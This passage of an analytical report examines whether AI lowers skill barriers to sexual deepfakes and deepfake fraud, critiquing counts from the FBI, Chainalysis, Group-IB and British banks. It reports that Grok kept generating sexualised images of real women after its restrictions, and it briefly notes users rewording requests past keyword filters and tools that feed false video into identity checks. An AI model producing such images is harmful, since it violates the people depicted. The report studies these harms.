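The episode looks like a natural experiment on safeguards, since the same product went from weak ones to stronger ones within two weeks. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were from late December to 11 January, and the number fell to 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

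Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still complying in February and March, when the Institute thought it had stopped. They sampled public conversations over five weeks, used a model to flag likely abuse, and had a person check every flagged case. About 3% of the conversations that produced an image were abusive, with cases throughout the period. They could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, but the share would have been under 6% even if all of those had been abusive.

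Comparing the January estimates of 41% and 65% with the 3% figure can't show whether the safeguards reduced abuse. The January estimates include every image that looked sexual, while the 3% includes only conversations with an explicit request about a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

The craze may have been fading anyway, and requests more than halved between February and March with no new restriction announced. Several governments had begun investigations, which could have deterred people posting under their own accounts. Some users probably moved to the private app or to nudify sites, in which case the public figures overstate the fall in abuse. Others may have reworded their requests so that a keyword search missed them. The paywall and the content rule also came within a week of each other,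 so their effects are hard to separate.

The restrictions very probably prevented many images, because most people lost free access and Grok began to refuse its most popular kind of request. How much of the fall they caused is unknown. X presumably has daily counts of requests and results for paying and non-paying users, which would help a lot in estimating it.

The paywall did not change the skill required, but a small payment and a traceable account can deter people from a task that anyone is able to do. By February and March, the remaining use was fairly concentrated. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users, of whom 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases and the nine most active for 20%.

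### More offenders, more images or more reports

Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of sexual deepfake images rose by 87% from 2022 to 2023. The number of offenders may not have risen, because existing offenders could each have made more images.

Reports to police and hotlines can rise faster than incidents do, because victims may become more willing to come forward. If victims report 10% of 100 incidents one year and 20% of 200 incidents the next, reports rise from 10 to 40 while incidents only double. To measure new offenders, police would need to record how many different people they identified and whether those people had made such images before.

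Surveys of teenagers avoid the reporting problem, but they don't count the people who make deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, but a single image could account for hundreds of those answers. In Spain, one in five young people told Save the Children that somebody had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were under 18, according to beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. That shows how common victims are, but not how many people made the images, because one pupil with an app can target a whole class.

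The school cases do provide indirect evidence that some offenders could not have made such fakes a few years earlier. Hardly any pupil has 3,000 varied pictures of a classmate's face, so a realistic fake of that classmate almost certainly came from one of the newer tools. The offender is also likely to be someone at the school, and few teenagers would have mastered the software that MrDeepFakes members struggled with.

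Activity after MrDeepFakes closed gives another indication. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) estimated what would have happened without the closure and the new law by comparing the deepfake sections of three other sites with those sites' sections for ordinary pornography. On one site, the deepfake section gained about 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. Over the 23 weeks measured, that adds up to about 2,560 extra contributors, more than had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023.

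Migration by the old uploaders therefore can't easily explain the whole increase. But "newly active" means only that an account had not posted for two months, so some of these people were returning. Others may have shared fakes someone else had made. The rise also began in March, before the law passed and MrDeepFakes closed. On another of the sites, the growth was in images labeled "AI-generated", which may include pictures of people who don't exist.

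The evidence makes it likely that there are more offenders than in 2023 and that some are schoolchildren, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of the increase. The fall in required skill is much better established than the increase in offenders.

### Harm without a later bottleneck

Sexual deepfakes are stronger evidence that AI lowers skill barriers than most cases in biology or hacking. In those cases a novice still has more to do after the AI has helped, but a sexual deepfake is harmful in itself. Once the AI has produced the image, no remaining step would usually stop an unskilled person, and publishing it takes only a few clicks.

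A fake doesn't have to be high quality to humiliate someone, either. Han and colleagues point out that viewers often know a video is fake and don't care, and that the trauma and the damage to a victim's reputation don't depend on how realistic it is.

The other strength of this case is that makers described what they needed in thousands of posts before easy tools became common. For most harmful tasks, researchers have to guess how many novices would have succeeded without AI. Websites also removed the need for another person's cooperation, which answers the main objection, that a buyer could already commission a fake or get one made with Photoshop. That buyer had to find someone willing to do it, pay them and show them the victim. Even then, a convincing video of a private victim with few photographs online used to be hard to get at any price.

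Few other crimes combine a real earlier skill barrier with the absence of later steps.

| Harmful task | Skill needed before AI | What remains after the AI has done its part |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake | Photo editing or difficult software | Nothing, though sharing it adds to the harm |
| Threatening messages | Almost none | Sending them |
| Blackmail with a fake nude | As for a sexual deepfake | Frightening the victim into paying and collecting the money |
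| Fraud with a live face swap | Technical set-up | Winning the victim's trust and laundering the money |
| Propaganda | Fluent writing | Getting people to read and believe it |
| Breaking into a company | Hacking | Avoiding defenders and making a profit |
| Producing a dangerous virus | Laboratory training | Obtaining materials and doing the practical work |

As with sexual deepfakes, AI has lowered the skill needed to make synthetic sexual images of children, and the harm requires no later step. Threats also require no later step, but they took hardly any skill before AI, so the main danger is volume. For blackmail, fraud and most of the other tasks in the table, a bank, an editor or a security team still has a chance to step in after the AI has finished. Victims of sexual deepfakes have no such protection, because removing an image quickly can limit its spread but can't prevent the original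 harm.

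## Deepfake fraud in complaint and loss figures

A fraudster using a deepfake still has to win the victim's trust and move the money, so easier impersonation doesn't necessarily lead to more successful fraud. Complaint and loss figures show that fraud is growing and that some of it involves AI, but they can't yet show how much of the growth AI caused.

### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) reports 1,008,597 complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime, and losses of $20.9 billion in 2025. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were labeled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

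The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. Analysts review complaints and add descriptive information where appropriate, but the definition doesn't require evidence that the offender used AI. A complaint about losing money on a fake "AI trading" platform would presumably qualify, even if the scammers used no AI. This could matter a great deal, because investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The label also covers chatbot text, so the $893 million is not a total for deepfakes.

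The label also misses cases, because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* therefore calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", which is true only if nearly all the labelled cases involved AI. A share of 2.2% could arise if 10% of complaints involved AI, a fifth of those victims mentioned it, and 0.2% of victims in the other complaints mentioned AI for some other reason. It could also arise if only 1% of complaints involved AI, all of those victims mentioned it, and so did 1.2% of the others.

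Some groups may also be more likely to mention AI. The label appears on 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. Young people may encounter more fraud that uses AI, or they may be quicker to recognise it.

The FBI did not label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to measure yet. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if all the AI-related losses were new in 2025 and would not have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that rise. Cases where victims didn't recognise the use of AI could increase this share, but nobody knows by how much.

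AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is largely because investment fraud, which tends to involve large losses, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but 7% of all complaints. The table compares average losses within each type of crime, calculated from the published totals.

| Type of crime | Share of complaints labelled AI-related | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
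|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 6.0% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 0.8% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | $224,100 | $123,000 |

Victims who mentioned AI lost more than average in some types of fraud and less in others. The largest difference was in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payment. Deepfakes of executives would often fall into this category. However, only 135 AI-related complaints were in this category, so a few large losses could account for the difference. The complaints listed by crime type in the full table add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, so comparisons by type leave out about 40% of them.

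### Do scammers earn more with AI?

Cryptocurrency payments can reveal that a scammer bought AI tools even if the victims never noticed the tools. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), presented to a US Senate committee, includes a comparison by her employer, Chainalysis, of scams with and without traceable links to Chinese sellers of AI tools such as face-swapping software. The linked scams took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others.

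The linked scams also received nine times as many transfers a day (35.1 compared with 3.89). Burns Koven takes this as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, and suggests it also makes larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the result as "the same operation reaching more people". But these were different operations, and those that bought AI may already have been larger.

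Suppose 100 large fraud operations take $5 million each, 800 small ones take $500,000 each, and AI has no effect on what any of them earns. Large operations have more to spend on tools, so 60% of them buy AI, compared with 5% of the small ones.

| | Bought AI | Did not buy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large operations ($5 million each) | 60 | 40 |
| Small operations ($500,000 each) | 40 | 760 |
| Average taken | $3.2 million | $725,000 |

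The operations that bought AI take in 4.4 times as much on average, although AI added nothing to their income. The real ratio of 4.5 could therefore come entirely from which scammers buy AI, or AI could account for some of it. The averages alone can't separate the two explanations.

Selection seems to be a large part of the explanation, given other figures in the same testimony. Scams that used phishing kits, which are packages for building fake websites and messages, were 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. It is more likely that large organisations buy all these products, including AI, than that buying a kit lets a small scammer earn hundreds of times as much.

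The figures also give little sign that AI led victims to make larger payments. Median daily revenue was $4,838 for linked scams and $518 for the others. Dividing each by that group's average number of transfers gives about $138 and $133 per transfer. This is only a rough check because it combines a median with an average, but it suggests linked scams earned more mainly by receiving more payments.

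Errors in the grouping could bias the ratio in either direction. Many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, so the unlinked group includes some AI users, which would make any real effect look smaller. But investigators probably know more of a large operation's wallets, so they are more likely to find a payment to an AI seller. That would make the linked group look richer even if small scammers used AI just as often.

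Blockchain records include dates, so researchers could compare operations' income before and after they bought AI, a comparison that would also help with Haotian's customers. Similar operations that bought AI later could serve as the comparison group. Researchers would need to check whether income was already rising before the purchase, since a growing business is more likely to buy new tools.

### Tools for passing identity checks

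Deepfakes can also deceive a bank directly. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges ask new customers to photograph an identity document and then appear on camera, as part of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A criminal who passes these checks with a deepfake can take out a loan in someone else's name or open an account for laundering money.

The World Economic Forum assessed 17 face-swapping tools from their documentation and websites, without testing them directly. According to the developers and sellers, five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could send the altered video into a live identity check. This evidence about face swapping therefore does not fully support the conclusion that even moderately good tools can deceive some identity checks.

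The same study covered eight tools, priced from about $10 to $3,000, that replace a device's camera feed with other video. Most had trouble with unpredictable instructions, such as a request to blink or smile, and they seemed unlikely to defeat modern checks reliably. Half worked only on devices whose built-in protections the user had removed. The researchers collected the tools between July 2024 and April 2025, so newer ones may be better. At the time, though, a beginner who bought a face-swapping tool would often still have needed technical help to get through a bank's check.

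Sellers do offer that help. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* lists prices of $10 to $50 for a custom deepfake image and up to $15 for a ready-made synthetic identity. The security company Group-IB found more than 300 dark web posts from 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned both "deepfake" and "KYC", and a 52% increase in the number of different usernames in 2025. That is about seven posts a month, which is few for a supposedly booming trade, but one post can reach thousands of buyers and one seller can use several names. The count therefore shows that a market exists but doesn't measure its size.

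Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) also reports 8,065 deepfake fraud attempts between January and August 2025, 80% of them in the last four months of that period. According to Biometric Update, all of them targeted the checks on loan applications at a single financial institution. One gang with automated software could have made most of them. We can't tell from this figure how much fraud deepfakes caused, even at that lender, without knowing how many attempts succeeded or how many applications there were in total.

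### Attempts, detections and losses

Detected attempts can rise while successful fraud falls. Suppose a bank receives 200 deepfake applications a year. It detects 100 in the first year and, with better software, 180 in the second. Detected attempts have risen by 80%, but the number that got through has fallen from 100 to 20.

Many figures about deepfake fraud measure something other than fraud. For example, the roughly $4 million that analysts traced to Haotian AI came from software sales, and the mentions of AI that Sundriyal and colleagues found on Dread were in conversations. The table shows what some of the most quoted figures measure.

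| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 22,364 | Complaints that refer to AI, some with no financial loss |
| Burns Koven | 4.5 times as much | Money taken by known scams with and without a traced link to an AI seller |
| Group-IB | More than 300 | Posts that mention deepfakes and identity checks |
| Group-IB | 8,065 | Recorded attempts at one lender, with no count of successes |
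| World Economic Forum | 17 | Face-swapping tools, judged by their published descriptions |

Security companies also publish large percentages that are hard to use because the starting number is missing. The World Economic Forum cites a figure from the identity verification company iProov that attacks feeding false video into identity checks rose 783% in 2024. That could mean a rise from 100 attacks to 883, or from 10,000 to 88,300. Citi puts deepfakes at 4.7% of all fraud attempts in 2024, up from 0.10% in 2022. That share could rise because deepfakes became more common or because companies recorded fewer attempts of other kinds.

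The choice of starting year also affects the trend. Group-IB found that the number of new dark web discussions with AI terms in the title rose by 371% between 2019 and 2025. All of that increase had happened by 2023, when there were 24,084 new discussions. There were 26,134 in 2024 and 23,621 in 2025, so the count fell slightly between 2023 and 2025.

Detection also changes over time, and the resulting revisions can easily hide a real trend or create the appearance of one. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) states that the company's estimates of illegal cryptocurrency activity since 2020 have grown by an average of 25% from one annual report to the next, partly because it keeps identifying more criminal organisations. Burns Koven put scam revenue for 2025 at at least $14 billion and expected later discoveries to raise the total above $17 billion.

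Companies that sell deepfake protection benefit when customers worry, which is a reason to want the counts behind their figures. They also repeat one another's figures. Group-IB puts "verified" losses from deepfake fraud at $347 million for the second quarter of 2025. Another Group-IB page gives $350 million for the same quarter and cites a report by a different company, Resemble.ai. The two figures are probably the same estimate, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

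### British bank losses

British banks' figures show the trend more clearly because the banks have published comparable data since 2020. The figures cover authorised fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts a case only if someone lost money, so an increase in failed attempts does not affect the total. Each case is an account or card, not a person, and losses include money that banks later recovered. UK Finance does not separate fraud that used AI from other fraud.

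The table combines figures from Nasdaq Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* and FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | £221.5 million | +40% |
| Purchase of goods or services | £118.1 million | +20% |
| Romance | £39.2 million | +23% |
| Impersonation of a bank, the police or another organisation | – | −12% |
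| All authorised fraud | £576.4 million | +19% |
| Unauthorised fraud, such as use of stolen cards | £703.4 million | −5% |

Impersonation fraud fell while cloned voices and fake faces became cheap to make. TechRound reports that losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 16% in 2024, when the number of cases was almost half its 2021 peak. Losses from fraud in which someone poses as a company's chief executive reached a record low in 2025. If cheap deepfakes had been enough to make this kind of fraud easy, losses should have risen.

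AI could still have made impersonation more effective while better defences reduced the total. UK Finance credits bank investment and public awareness for the fall, though it represents the banks and so has an interest in that explanation. Banks also had a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments after 7 October 2024, when new protections made reimbursement of victims mandatory (Payment Systems Regulator, *APP Fraud Survey 2025*, 2025).

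Some impersonation also appears under other headings. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment would normally count as investment fraud, and a swapped face on a dating site as romance fraud. Losses from both rose sharply in 2025, which fits the claim that deepfakes help scammers build trust. But romance losses had fallen by 17% in 2024, when Haotian AI was already selling live face swaps. A single year's increase is weak evidence that AI was responsible.

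The number of investment fraud cases rose by 26% and the average loss per case by about 11%, which together produce the 40% increase in losses. Most of the increase therefore came from a higher number of successful frauds. The figures can't show whether criminals made more attempts or succeeded more often. The figures also change after publication. The 40% increase implies 2024 losses of about £158 million, while TechRound reported the original figure as £144.4 million.

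In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the fraud detection company BioCatch says scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025, compared with the 19% rise in authorised fraud losses across the industry. Criminals may have made many more attempts with less success, or BioCatch may have become better at noticing attempts. The two figures cover different institutions, so comparing them doesn't establish either explanation.

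News reports have nonetheless attributed the rise to AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* also reports the 12% fall in impersonation losses, which scammers' use of AI doesn't help explain. Burns Koven describes a 1,400% increase in impersonation scams in 2025, but her figure covers cryptocurrency scams worldwide, including a huge wave of fake road-toll messages. Scammers may have moved from bank transfers to cryptocurrency, so neither trend can show how impersonation fraud changed overall.

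Fraud totals can rise because people make more payments, even if the risk per payment stays the same. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers a newer British system for paying directly from a bank account. Banks told the organisation anecdotally that fraud was growing broadly in line with the number of payments, and that it was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally.

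### What a usable series would record

A better series would have investigators check a random sample of confirmed frauds for AI use, whatever the victim believed. They would need an "unknown" category alongside "AI used" and "AI not used", because many victims have no recording of the call. If the share of frauds involving deepfakes rose from 2% one year to 4% the next, a sample of about 1,150 cases a year would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. British banks confirmed more than four million cases in 2025, far more than the sample would require.

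Banks would also need to publish how many payments and identity checks they handled, how many fraud attempts they detected, and how many frauds succeeded. When they change their detection software, they could run the old and new versions together for a few months to measure how much of an apparent rise in fraud attempts came from the new software.

These records would show how common deepfakes are in fraud, but not how much fraud they cause. A bank could estimate how much they cause when it introduces a new deepfake detector, by first using it on a randomly chosen half of account applications. Suppose 0.5% of the accounts opened without the detector later turn out to be fraudulent, and 0.4% of those opened with it do. The deepfakes the detector catches would then account for about a fifth of the fraud. The bank would have to link repeat applications, since a criminal whom the detector stops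 may apply again.

To learn about the skill barrier, investigators would also have to record whether the offenders had appeared in earlier cases, because bank losses alone don't show whether beginners or established gangs caused them. New phones, accounts and cryptocurrency wallets would be only weak evidence of beginners, since professional criminals often replace theirs.
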